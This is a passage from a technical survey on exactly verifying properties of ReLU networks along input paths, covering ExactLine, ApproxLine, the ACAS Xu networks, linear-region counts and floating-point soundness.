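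To prove this, take a piece with endpoints P and P′ whose outputs both satisfy c·y ≤ d. Any point x on the piece has the form (1 − β)P + βP′, and f is affine there, so

c·f(x) = (1 − β)·c·f(P) + β·c·f(P′) ≤ (1 − β)·d + β·d = d.

The same holds for every inequality in the list, so f(x) lies in Y. Conversely, the endpoints are on the path, so an endpoint whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample. The check is therefore sound and complete, apart from rounding errors. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the same fact in SyReNN, with the corners of polygons in place of endpoints.

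The check also works for strict inequalities, such as "the score is positive" and "class k has the highest score", which means that the score of k exceeds each of the others. In the example, the score is positive at −1, 0, 0.75 and 1, which proves that it is positive everywhere from −1 to 1. The point z = 2 is a counterexample for the full path.

The check can give the wrong answer when Y is not convex. Suppose a classifier has three classes and either A or B is acceptable. At one end of a piece the scores for A, B and C are (3, 0, 2), so the classifier picks A. At the other end they are (0, 3, 2), so it picks B. At the midpoint they are (1.5, 1.5, 2), so it picks C. The check passes because both endpoints are acceptable, even though the midpoint violates the property.

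Natural safety requirements can have this form. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, quote a requirement that the aircraft networks must command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Four of the five possible advisories are turns, so the acceptable outputs are a union of four sets. The forbidden set, in which the network selects "clear of conflict", is convex, so the analyst can compute its intersection with each piece and check that the intersection is empty.

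### Decision boundaries and exact shares

Finding the part of a piece that lies in a convex set takes one division per inequality. The margin h = d − c·f(x) changes linearly along the piece, from h₀ at one end to h₁ at the other. If these have opposite signs, the margin is zero at

β = h₀ / (h₀ − h₁).

Each inequality then holds on the whole piece, on none of it, or on the part to one side of this point. All the inequalities hold together on the intersection of these parts, which is a single interval, possibly empty. In the three-class example, C overtakes A at β = 1/3 and B overtakes C at β = 2/3, so C is the top class on the middle third of the piece.

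The share of the path on which the property holds is the sum over all pieces of

(αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ) × (length of the interval in β).

In the worked example, the first four points in the table bound three pieces on which the property holds throughout, and these make up 2/3 of the latent path. The property also holds on half of the last piece, which adds 1/6, for a total of 5/6. Mirman and colleagues track these shares as weights. Each piece's weight is its share of the latent path, and splitting a piece divides its weight in proportion. Since the score starts out positive, the attribute consistency of this path is also 5/6.

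In program analysis, the set of all inputs that the network maps into Y is called the weakest precondition. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) compute it for two-dimensional sets of inputs in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*. They point out that the decision boundary is straight within each linear region, so linear algebra finds it exactly. On a path, the boundary within a piece is normally a single point.

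Occasionally the margin is zero along a whole piece, because ReLU outputs are often zero. The loan network's approval score, for example, is zero for the first third of the decade, so it is positive on two thirds of that path and nonnegative on all of it. An analyst has to decide which of these conditions the specification means before reporting the share of the path that satisfies it.

### The "strong left" that sampling missed

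Exact decision boundaries changed what people could see in the aircraft networks mentioned earlier. *Reluplex* (2017), which presents a verifier of the same name, reports that the developers of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

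Sotoudeh and Thakur found "strong left" inside a stretch of "weak left" on a line that represents a head-on encounter, where only distance varies and the other four inputs are fixed. On each linear piece that ExactLine returned, they could solve for the points where the advisory changes. In the "strong left" interval, the advised turn is twice as fast as at slightly shorter or longer distances.

They also held the distance fixed and varied the direction of the intruder. The network receives positions as a distance and an angle, so this arc on the map is also a straight line in the input space. Drawing many lines of both kinds on one map gave a grid of exact results. The grid showed more pockets of strong turns, and an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can trigger a weak left turn, toward the intruder. Most of this was missing from the sampled map. The grid covers only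 the lines, so it would not show an odd advisory that fits entirely between them.

A verifier for whole regions doesn't have such gaps, but it can be slow. *Reluplex* reports 19,355 seconds, over five hours, to prove that one network advises "strong right" whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The verifier timed out on another property. ExactLine took seconds per line. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running ExactLine first to look for counterexamples, and using the verifier only if it finds none. This order seems sensible, since a single bad point on a line is enough to refute a claim about a region.

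The danger of the "strong left" interval depends on what happens next, because the network issues a new advisory every second and the aircraft may leave the interval quickly. Bak and Tran analyzed the full loop of advisory, turn and new position by working backward from collisions. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the original networks let the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. This shows that the prototype system as a whole is unsafe, but not that this interval causes collisions.

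### Constant slope and constant gradient

A neuron can switch on or off without changing the linear function that the network computes. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, although both neurons switch at zero. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found that the literature uses six definitions of a linear region, which give different counts. Some depend on which neurons are on, and others only on the function that the network computes. ExactLine splits the path where neurons switch, so its list of pieces can be longer than necessary.

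The worked example has such an extra point at z = 0, where the chain of images turns a corner but the score is 1 on both sides. An analyst who cares only about the score can remove this point, which leaves three pieces. A point Pᵢ can be removed if f(Pᵢ) equals the value interpolated from its two neighbors. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the test as whether Pᵢ lies on the segment between its neighbors, but that is true of every point on a straight path, so the test has to include the outputs. They add that on real networks the list is usually minimal already, because the functions have so many dimensions.

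Removing extra points is harmless when checking a property along the path, but it can cause errors in calculations that use gradients. The directional derivative is the rate at which the output changes along the path. The gradient contains the rate of change for each input coordinate, so it also describes how the output would change just off the path. By definition, a linear partitioning has a constant directional derivative on each piece, but the gradient can still change within a piece.

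A two-input network shows the difference:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−y), on the path from (−1, −1) to (1, 1).

At the point (p, p) the output is p, so f is affine on the whole path and a single piece satisfies the definition. However, f depends only on y on the first half, where its gradient is (0, 1), and only on x on the second half, where its gradient is (1, 0). The directional derivative along the path is the same on both halves.

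ExactLine's ReLU rule does put a breakpoint in the middle, because both neurons switch there. More generally, Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that if all the kinks in a network come from ReLUs and the algorithm splits at every sign change, the gradient is constant within each piece wherever it is defined. It may be undefined if the path runs along the border between two linear regions, as with ReLU(y) on a path where y is always zero.

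They needed this stronger result for integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its input features. The attribution for feature i is the change in that feature from a baseline input to the actual input, multiplied by the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight path between them. In the two-input network, x and y each receive 1, which adds up to the total change in output of 2. Merging the two pieces and using the gradient at a point on the second half would have given 2 to x and 0 to y.

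Before ExactLine, users estimated the average from a few dozen to a thousand sampled gradients. Because the gradient is constant on each piece, the exact average is a finite sum. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the estimates with the exact values on three image classifiers and found that the usual estimates were off by 25%, 24% and 45% on average. Getting within 5% took between 137 and 269 samples with the usual method, which uses the gradient at the start of each step, and between 92 and 223 with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at both ends of a step. The official implementation of integrated gradients later switched to the trapezoidal rule.

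## When exact splitting is affordable, and when it stops being exact

ExactLine passes every endpoint on its list through the remaining layers, so its running time and memory use grow with the number of pieces. Depending on its weights, a network can have a single piece on a path or more than any computer could store. The trained classifiers that researchers have measured had hundreds or thousands of pieces on a path.

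### The worst case

Each neuron in the next layer switches at most once on a piece, so a layer of n neurons cuts the piece into at most n + 1 parts. Qi and colleagues multiply these factors to bound the number of pieces on a path:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_l + 1),

where n₁ to n_l are the widths of the l hidden layers. If every layer has d neurons, the bound grows like dˡ, which is how Sotoudeh and Thakur state it. It is polynomial in the width but exponential in the depth. The aircraft networks described above have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is 51⁶, or about 17.6 billion. Doubling the width of every layer would multiply this by about 60, whereas doubling the number of layers would square it.

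Counting pieces on a line, which ExactLine does as a by-product of splitting it, is still much easier than counting regions in the whole input space. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3SAT problem. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is NP-hard under most of their six definitions of a region.

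### The tent map

A very small network shows that exponential growth with depth really happens. The tent map

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Now feed its output into a second copy. While x covers the first half of the path, T(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the second copy rises and falls once. On the second half, T(x) covers the interval backwards, and the second copy rises and falls again. T(T(x)) therefore has four pieces, and each further copy doubles the number. Twenty copies use 40 neurons and produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces. The construction goes back to *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) and now appears in textbooks such as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024).

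Qi and colleagues also invert their bound to show that a network with L hidden layers needs at least L(Q^(1/L) − 1) neurons to produce Q pieces. For 2²⁰ pieces, the minimum is 1,048,575 neurons in a single layer but only 20 neurons across 20 layers. The tent map comes close to this minimum because only one of the two neurons in each copy switches inside the path.

However, the twenty copies together have a slope of 2²⁰ or −2²⁰ everywhere, so the output crosses its full range in about a millionth of the path. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the norm of the weights needed to represent this function grows exponentially with the number of copies. Multiplying each copy by a factor of at most 1/2 keeps its output from exceeding 1/2, where the next copy would bend, so the composition has two pieces however many copies it contains.

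Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that adding a small amount of Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network of this kind also removed most of its pieces.

### Networks with random weights

Exponential counts need carefully arranged weights, so Hanin and Rolnick asked how many pieces a network has at the start of training, when its weights are random. They proved that the average number on a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons times the segment's length. On average, a deep network has no more pieces than a shallow one with about as many neurons.

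Along the path, each neuron's input is a piecewise-linear function. With ordinary random weights, this function does not swing up and down very often, so it crosses zero only a few times. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints, whichever layer it is in.

Suppose the network has one input t between −1 and 1, and each first-layer neuron computes b + wt, with b and w drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The neuron switches at t = −b/w, which lies between −1 and 1 when |b| < |w|. By symmetry this happens half the time, so 64 neurons give 32 breakpoints and 33 pieces on average.

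*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) extends this calculation to deeper layers. In the same setting, a second-layer neuron adds about a third of a breakpoint on average, and a third-layer neuron adds about 0.23. A network with three layers of 64 neurons should therefore have about 69 pieces, and simulated networks had 68.7 on average. The worst-case bound for this architecture is 65³, or 274,625.

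The result holds for any piecewise-linear activation function, not only ReLU. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2022) show in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that, under their assumptions about the random weights, the expected density of pieces along a path grows at most in proportion to the depth, the width and the number of linear pieces in the activation function.

### What training does to the count

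Experiments suggest that training doesn't push the weights toward the worst case, although no theorem guarantees this. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the pieces on lines through the origin and a random training image. The count began close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and over 20 epochs it stayed within a small constant factor of where it started. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they found no explosion in the number of activation patterns even when networks had to memorize their training data, a task that should make that number as large as possible.

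Training seems to raise or lower the number of breakpoints depending on where the path runs. Özkan and Hirsch trained classifiers on measurements of benign and malignant breast tumors. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, training reduced the number of breakpoints by 24% on segments between two malignant cases and by 22% on segments between two benign ones, but increased it by 19% on segments from one class to the other. The changes were largest in the deepest layers. If image networks behave the same way, a path along which an attribute should stay constant will take less computation to analyze than one that crosses a decision boundary. However, this evidence comes from a single small dataset with 30 numbers per patient.

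Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the density of region boundaries near the training data. Late in training, this density can drop suddenly at about the time the network becomes more robust to small disturbances. Their formula for the density suggests that these changes coincide because a neuron contributes most where its input is close to zero and changes steeply, so a network with gentler slopes tends to have fewer boundaries.

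The number of linear regions also depends on the training task. On two-dimensional slices of the input space, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) finds fewer regions in networks trained without labels than in those trained with labels, at comparable accuracy.

A network with few regions can still be a poor one. Qi and colleagues trained small networks on increasing numbers of randomly labeled points. Once the task became hard enough, the trained networks had far fewer regions and had often failed to form useful decision boundaries.

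### Counts on photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces in three convolutional networks that classify CIFAR10 images, which are small color photographs of ten kinds of objects. On lines from a black image to the test images, the networks averaged about 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces per line. Most neurons kept the same sign along the whole line, so they added no breakpoints.

Exact splitting is practical at these counts. Sotoudeh and Thakur later reported that SyReNN took 20.8, 183.3 and 615.5 seconds for 100 lines on a small, a medium and a large convolutional network, an average of 0.2 to 6.2 seconds per line. The time grew about thirtyfold from the smallest network to the largest, while the number of pieces in the earlier experiment grew only about fivefold. Each endpoint also has to pass through a larger network, which probably explains most of the difference.

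The direction of the line also affects the number of linear pieces. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. One well-known explanation is that networks are too linear, which assumes that the original and altered images lie in the same linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this assumption by counting the pieces on the segment between the two images, and found many.

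There were usually more pieces toward the adversarial example than in a random direction. In one set of normally trained networks, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36, although for a quarter of the images it was 0.99 or less. The gradient also varied substantially between pieces. Averaged along the segment, it differed from its value at the original image by more than 250%. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measured how far a linear approximation stayed accurate in MNIST networks, rather than counting pieces. After training, this distance was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and about 1.2 in the least sensitive ones.

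Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or being robust gives it fewer pieces. Patel and Montúfar's formula suggests a common cause, since robust training tends to flatten slopes. Whatever the explanation, an exact analysis of a robustly trained detector should take less computation.

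### Why generators have more pieces

A classifier can ignore most changes in its input. As a head turns, the "bald" score may barely change, and a nearly constant function needs few linear pieces. But a generator has to produce a different picture at every angle. On each piece, its output is a linear blend of the pictures at the two ends, so with only a few pieces, most of the pictures along the path would look like double exposures.

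Suppose a generator draws a bright dot that moves along a row of 64 pixels, lighting up one pixel at a time. The path through these pictures must have at least 63 straight segments, because the 64 pictures span 63 dimensions and each segment adds at most one. The same argument applies to any generator whose pictures vary in many independent ways along a path.

Mirman and colleagues therefore expect better generators to produce more segments, and suggest thinking of the number of segments as the model's "generative resolution". The detector then splits these segments further. Hanin and Rolnick's result also holds for curves, which suggests that the number of breakpoints the detector adds grows with the length of the curve the image traces in pixel space. But their theorem assumes random weights, and most of the experiments on trained networks used small classifiers. An analyst can estimate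 the computation needed for a particular generator by running ExactLine on a few short parts of the interpolation path and extrapolating.

### Memory and time

At each layer, ExactLine stores one value per neuron for every endpoint. With 10,000 endpoints, a layer of 60,000 neurons and four bytes per number, this takes

10,000 × 60,000 × 4 bytes = 2.4 GB.

An affine layer needs memory for both its inputs and its outputs, so peak memory use can be higher. Ten times as many endpoints would take 24 GB. Mirman and colleagues ran exact analyses of face paths on a graphics card with 12 GB, and those analyses often ran out of memory.

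The final results take up far less space than the intermediate values. For 100,000 endpoints and 40 attribute scores, they fit in 16 MB. When memory runs short, ExactLine's implementation therefore processes the path in parts and keeps only the positions and final outputs of each. SyReNN can also pause some parts until memory becomes available. Dividing the path doesn't change the result, apart from adding a few endpoints at the cuts. It lowers peak memory but not the total work, so it doesn't make a path with billions of pieces feasible.

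The slowest cases that Sotoudeh and Thakur describe are large networks for ImageNet, whose photographs are much bigger than CIFAR10's. Storing the neuron values for thousands of endpoints often took hundreds of gigabytes, and a single run took over an hour, mostly spent on very large MaxPool layers. A ReLU needs one comparison per neuron and piece, whereas a 3 by 3 MaxPool window, whose largest entry may change up to eight times, can need about 70.

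Those runs used CPUs in 2019, and the paper predicts that GPUs would help. Another option is to replace MaxPool with average pooling, which outputs the mean of each window. Average pooling is an affine map and adds no breakpoints, but the analyst would have to train a new network. Image generators usually enlarge their intermediate images and don't need MaxPool, so the extra breakpoints from MaxPool normally arise in the detector.

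### Rounding moves the breakpoints

ExactLine is exact only if the arithmetic is exact. Both ExactLine and SyReNN use floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision, so the computed breakpoints are slightly off. Sotoudeh and Thakur consider these errors small and easy to interpret, since each one only moves an endpoint slightly.

The tent map is an extreme case. Composing 30 copies of it gives breakpoints 2⁻³⁰ apart, but single-precision numbers just below 1 are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so each of those numbers would have to represent 64 different breakpoints.

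Rounding hardly affects the share of a path on which a property holds, because shifting a decision boundary by a millionth of the path changes the share by only a millionth. Rounding can matter more when proving that the property holds at every point. If the lowest "bald" score on the path is 0.3, a rounding error of 0.00001 cannot change its sign, but if the lowest score is 0.000001, the same error could hide a violation. Reports of such proofs should therefore include the smallest margin.

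For users who need full precision, the SyReNN paper suggests either computing with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, or doing a fast first run and then confirming the results at higher precision. Other verifiers often enlarge each set slightly to cover the rounding error. This doesn't suit an algorithm for lines or polygons, because the enlarged set, though thin, extends in every dimension.

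Exact fractions make the proof correct for the ideal network, but the deployed network rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how much this can matter. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one machine or run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

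Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can bound the ideal network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one. They also built networks with hidden backdoors that detect the order or precision of the operations and change the network's behavior in response. These networks misled every verifier tested. An attacker has to build such a network deliberately, so the finding matters most to someone judging a network from an untrusted source. Rounding differences are normally tiny in an honestly trained network, but *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers.

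A textbook bound limits the rounding error in a sum of n products to at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition, where u is about 6·10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the bound is 0.006. An analyst can carry such bounds through all the layers and require the final margin to exceed the accumulated bound. However, the bounds grow from layer to layer and may end up far larger than the real errors.

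Other researchers verify the program code itself, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In the basic setup, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 tasks, gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 but got 121 wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses the network as it actually runs, using limits on how fast the output can change with the input. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error, as another option, but using it would change how the network runs.

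### Smooth activations have no pieces

Rounding changes the list of breakpoints only slightly. Smooth activation functions, such as tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) and GELU, have no breakpoints. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. Softmax attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies vectors computed from the input with one another, then applies exponentials and a division.

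In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur reported that nearly all the leading image-recognition models supplied with the software library PyTorch were piecewise linear. Vision transformers, which have since become common, are not piecewise linear. The restriction is even more severe for generators. Stable Diffusion and similar models remove noise in many steps, using smooth activations and softmax attention. They also normalize intermediate values by dividing by a standard deviation computed from the current image. StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator, uses a piecewise-linear activation but multiplies its features by factors computed from the same latent vector. The features and the factors both change along a path, so their product is a curve. ExactLine therefore applies mainly to smaller convolutional autoencoders and older generator designs.

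Even some of those are excluded, because many older generators apply tanh to the finished image to keep pixel values between −1 and 1. When a detector follows the generator, the analyst cannot drop this tanh the way one can drop a sigmoid after the final score. The analyst can instead replace tanh with a piecewise-linear approximation. With a kink every 0.1, the approximation stays within 0.001 of tanh, about an eighth of one step on a 256-step brightness scale.

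Replacing the tanh with a piecewise-linear approximation would add many breakpoints. A pixel whose value before the tanh changes by 1 passes ten kinks, so 4,096 such pixels would add about 41,000 breakpoints. The proof would also apply only to the approximation. To cover the real generator, the analyst has to allow an error of 0.001 in every pixel that enters the detector, and the set of possible images is then no longer a chain of segments.

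Verifiers for smooth networks usually bound each activation function between two straight lines. Between 0 and 1, for example, tanh lies above the line that joins its endpoints and below its tangent at 0.5. These lines are up to 0.094 apart. If the verifier splits the range at 0.5 and bounds each half separately, the largest gap shrinks to 0.024. In general, halving the range cuts the gap to about a quarter.

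Cutting a path into N equal parts reduces the gaps between the linear bounds roughly in proportion to 1/N², for N times the work. A box in a 32-dimensional latent space would need N³² parts for the same reduction in every direction. Linear bounds on a finely divided path can therefore be tight and sound for a network with tanh or GELU, although they never become exact.

Attention is harder to bound than ReLUs. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) presents SecureCROWN, a verifier for ReLU networks, and discusses what extending it would require. Sigmoid and tanh would each need their own linear bounds. Attention would first need mature bounds for its products and softmax, and verifying these tightly on large networks remains much more complex than verifying ReLUs.

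## Replacing pieces with boxes to save memory

ExactLine stores every breakpoint of a path, even where hundreds of them lie close together and the property holds by a wide margin. ApproxLine can replace the pieces in such a cluster with a single box, so it stores fewer points. It can still produce a valid proof, but it may fail to prove a property that is true.

### Segments and boxes in one list

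At each layer, ApproxLine keeps a list of line segments and boxes that together contain every vector of neuron values the path can produce there. A segment takes two vectors to store, its endpoints. A box also takes two, either its lower and upper corners or its centre c and radius r, where r is half the box's width in each coordinate.

The list starts with one segment, the latent path. ApproxLine treats segments as ExactLine does: it finds the breakpoints for the current layer, splits the segments there and maps the endpoints to the next layer. Boxes go through interval arithmetic. An affine layer Ax + b changes the centre and radius to

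c′ = Ac + b and r′ = |A|r,

where |A| is the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU then maps the lower corner c′ − r′ to ReLU(c′ − r′) and the upper corner c′ + r′ to ReLU(c′ + r′). The result is still one box, however many neurons switch inside it, whereas a segment may split again at every later ReLU.

Mirman and colleagues include pseudocode for these steps, but it applies the ReLU only to boxes. A working program also has to apply the ReLU to the endpoints of each segment after splitting.

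Before a layer, ApproxLine may relax the list with two operators:

- The bounding-box operator replaces a segment from u to v with the smallest box around it, which runs from min(uᵢ, vᵢ) to max(uᵢ, vᵢ) in each coordinate i.
- The merge operator replaces several boxes with the smallest box that contains them all.

Boxing a single segment saves no memory at that layer. If a program stores each shared endpoint of a chain only once, boxing one segment in the middle adds two points, because the neighboring segments still need its endpoints. Merging m adjacent segments from the middle of a chain into one box saves m − 3 points, so the merge must cover at least four segments to save memory immediately.

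Mirman and colleagues illustrate the relaxation with a chain of two-pixel images that joins (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). A ReLU sets the negative values to zero and splits two of the four segments, which leaves six segments with seven nodes. A single box, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 2 and 4.5, covers the first five segments. Storing the box and the remaining segment takes four points instead of seven.

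The last layer of this example computes two class scores, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₁ − 0.25x₂, and the property requires the first to be higher. On the box, interval arithmetic bounds the first score between 1 and 2.75 and the second between −1.125 and 0.5, so the property holds there and the relaxation has not changed the result. The remaining segment ends at a point where the scores are 2.75 and 3, which violates the property.

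An analyst can often get a better bound from a box by computing the difference between the scores directly than by comparing their separate ranges. Here the difference is −0.5x₁ + 0.75x₂, which is at least 1 on the box. Comparing the ranges guarantees a difference of only 0.5.

### Why the proof is still valid

The soundness argument is an induction over the layers. Let Aᵢ be the union of all segments and boxes before layer Lᵢ, and suppose that Aᵢ contains every value the path can produce at that point. This is true at the start, because A₀ is the path itself. Relaxation replaces Aᵢ with a set A′ᵢ that contains it, so no value is lost. Splitting and mapping the segments gives their exact images, and interval arithmetic gives boxes that contain the images of the old boxes. Therefore

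Lᵢ[A′ᵢ] ⊆ Aᵢ₊₁,

and Aᵢ₊₁ contains every value the path can produce after the layer.

The property holds on the whole path if every segment and box after the last layer lies inside the set Y of acceptable outputs. For an inequality w·y ≤ d, the program checks both endpoints of each segment. For a box with center c and half-widths r, it only needs to compare d with the largest value of w·y, which is w·c + |w|·r.

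The induction holds whichever segments the program boxes. A poor choice can prevent the program from finding a proof, but it cannot produce a false one, so a simple heuristic is good enough.

When the check fails, the analyst should check whether a segment or a box caused the failure. A box never turns back into a segment, so every segment in the final list is the exact image of some part of the path, and any point on it outside Y is a real counterexample. A box that extends outside Y doesn't show whether the image of the path does too. If the program recorded which stretch of the path each box came from, the analyst can repeat the analysis exactly on those stretches alone.

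A program that never replaces pieces with boxes does the same analysis as ExactLine. One that boxes the whole latent path at the start does pure interval arithmetic, which is fast but very imprecise. In a 32-dimensional latent space, a box around a path whose endpoints differ in every coordinate has about 4.3 billion corners, only two of which lie on the path.

Between these extremes, rounding the bounds outward covers floating-point errors in the boxes but not in the segments.

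### Why one convex set is not enough

A small network shows why ApproxLine keeps a list of separate sets. Its generator turns a single latent variable into two pixels,

g(z) = (ReLU(z), ReLU(−z)), with z from −2 to 2,

and its classifier computes the score

s = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which should be positive. For pixel values that are not negative, s equals 0.5 − min(x₁, x₂). The classifier therefore objects only when both pixels have a brightness of 0.5 or more, as in a double exposure.

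The generator never lights both pixels at once. As z rises from −2 to 0, the image goes from (0, 2) to (0, 0), and as z rises from 0 to 2, it goes on to (2, 0). The score is 0.5 at every point of the path.

Any convex set that contains the endpoint images (0, 2) and (2, 0) also contains their average, (1, 1), where s = −0.5. A verifier that encloses all the images in one convex set therefore cannot prove the property, no matter how tightly the set fits.

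Mirman and colleagues make the same argument about the double exposures of the turning head. A convex analysis of faces could still succeed, since a detector might happen to give the right answer on double exposures too. But the verifier would have to prove the property for pictures that the generator never produces and that the detector probably never saw in training.

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. Replacing a set with its exact hull does not change the result of testing a linear property at that same layer. For example, suppose the property is that the total brightness x₁ + x₂ is at most 2. Every image on the path satisfies this, so every average of those images does too, including (1, 1).

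The harm comes from nonlinear layers after the hull. In the example, the classifier's two ReLUs turn the image (1, 1) into (1, 0), a pair of values that no image on the path produces. If the verifier keeps the exact chain until after these ReLUs, the pairs lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (2, 2), which is already convex and has s = 0.5 everywhere.

### What a box loses

ApproxLine begins the same example with two segments at the image layer, one for negative z and one for positive z. Replacing the segment for negative z with a box loses no precision. On that segment, x₁ is 0 and x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 0, so both ReLUs output zero and interval arithmetic gives exactly 0.5 for s.

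The proof fails if we replace the segment for positive z with its bounding box. The segment is horizontal, so the box is the segment itself and adds no false images. Since x₂ is 0 on the segment, x₁ and x₁ − x₂ are equal and cancel out in s. But interval arithmetic treats them as if they could vary independently from 0 to 2, so it bounds s between −1.5 and 2.5.

The proof would work with smaller boxes. If x₁ varies by at most w within a box, interval arithmetic shows that s is at least 0.5 − w, which is positive whenever the box is narrower than 0.5. Five boxes of width 0.4 cover the segment.

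| Sets at the image layer | Bounds on s | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two segments | 0.5 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Box for negative z, segment for positive z | 0.5 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Segment for negative z, box for positive z | −1.5 to 2.5 | No |
| One box for the whole path | −1.5 to 2.5 | No |
| Segment for negative z, five boxes for positive z | 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes |

A zonotope analysis also succeeds if the analyst splits the input at z = 0 and runs each half separately. No neuron changes sign inside either half, so there is no bend for the zonotope to cover. For positive z, it represents x₁ and x₁ − x₂ as the same expression, 1 + ε with ε between −1 and 1, and the two cancel exactly.

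With exact convex hulls, any cut between z = −2/3 and z = 2/3 is close enough to the bend. For example, after a cut at z = 0.1, the hull of the images on the left is a triangle with corners (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0.1, 0), and s is above 0.4 on all of it. In larger networks, an analyst may therefore need far fewer cuts than there are breakpoints, if the property holds with some margin.

### Choosing which segments to box

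The bounding box of a segment contains only points within half the segment's length of its midpoint, so short segments give small boxes. Later layers can still enlarge a small box greatly. In the last layer of the face generator that Mirman and colleagues used, most output values are weighted sums of 144 inputs, from a 3 by 3 window across 16 channels. If moving along a segment changes each of the 144 terms by 1, up or down at random, the sum typically changes by about 12, the square root of 144, because most of the changes cancel. Interval arithmetic has to allow for a change of 144. This overestimate can recur in every layer that follows.

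Mirman and colleagues therefore box the shorter segments, using a heuristic with two parameters. The relaxation percentage p, between 0 and 1, limits how long a boxed segment may be, and the clustering parameter k limits how many segments go into one box. Before each convolutional layer, the heuristic works as follows:

1. Select every chain of connected segments with more than 1,000 nodes, and leave shorter chains alone.
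2. Measure all the segments in the chain and find the p-th percentile of their lengths. With p = 0.02, about 2% of the segments are no longer than this.
3. Walk along the chain and box each segment. Stop at the end of the chain, at a segment longer than the percentile, or when the walk has visited more than t/k nodes, where t is the number of nodes in the chain.
4. Merge all the boxes from this walk into one.
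5. Skip the next segment, which stays exact, and start a new walk on the rest of the chain.

When a long segment stops a walk, that segment is the one skipped. Without the skip, the next walk would begin at the same segment and stop immediately.

A chain of 10,000 segments has 10,001 nodes. Setting p = 1 removes the limit on length, so with k = 100, each walk boxes 100 segments and skips one. This produces 100 boxes and 99 separate segments, which together require 398 points instead of 10,001. The number of boxes is close to k, and lowering k gives fewer, larger boxes.

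With p = 0.02, only about 200 of the 10,000 segments are short enough to box. If they form two runs of 100 in the middle of the chain, merging them saves 194 points. If no two are adjacent, they can't be merged, and the list gets slightly longer. The boxes may still save memory later because they never split again, but such a low p cannot relieve a serious memory shortage by itself.

After creating the new boxes, the program in the pseudocode saves more memory by deleting any other segment or box that lies entirely inside one of them. If the chain later passes through the same region again, the program doesn't have to store that part separately.

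Mirman and colleagues obtain exact results by setting p to 0. Taken literally, step 3 would still box the shortest segment, because its length doesn't exceed the minimum. Anyone reimplementing the method should therefore switch the heuristic off for exact runs.

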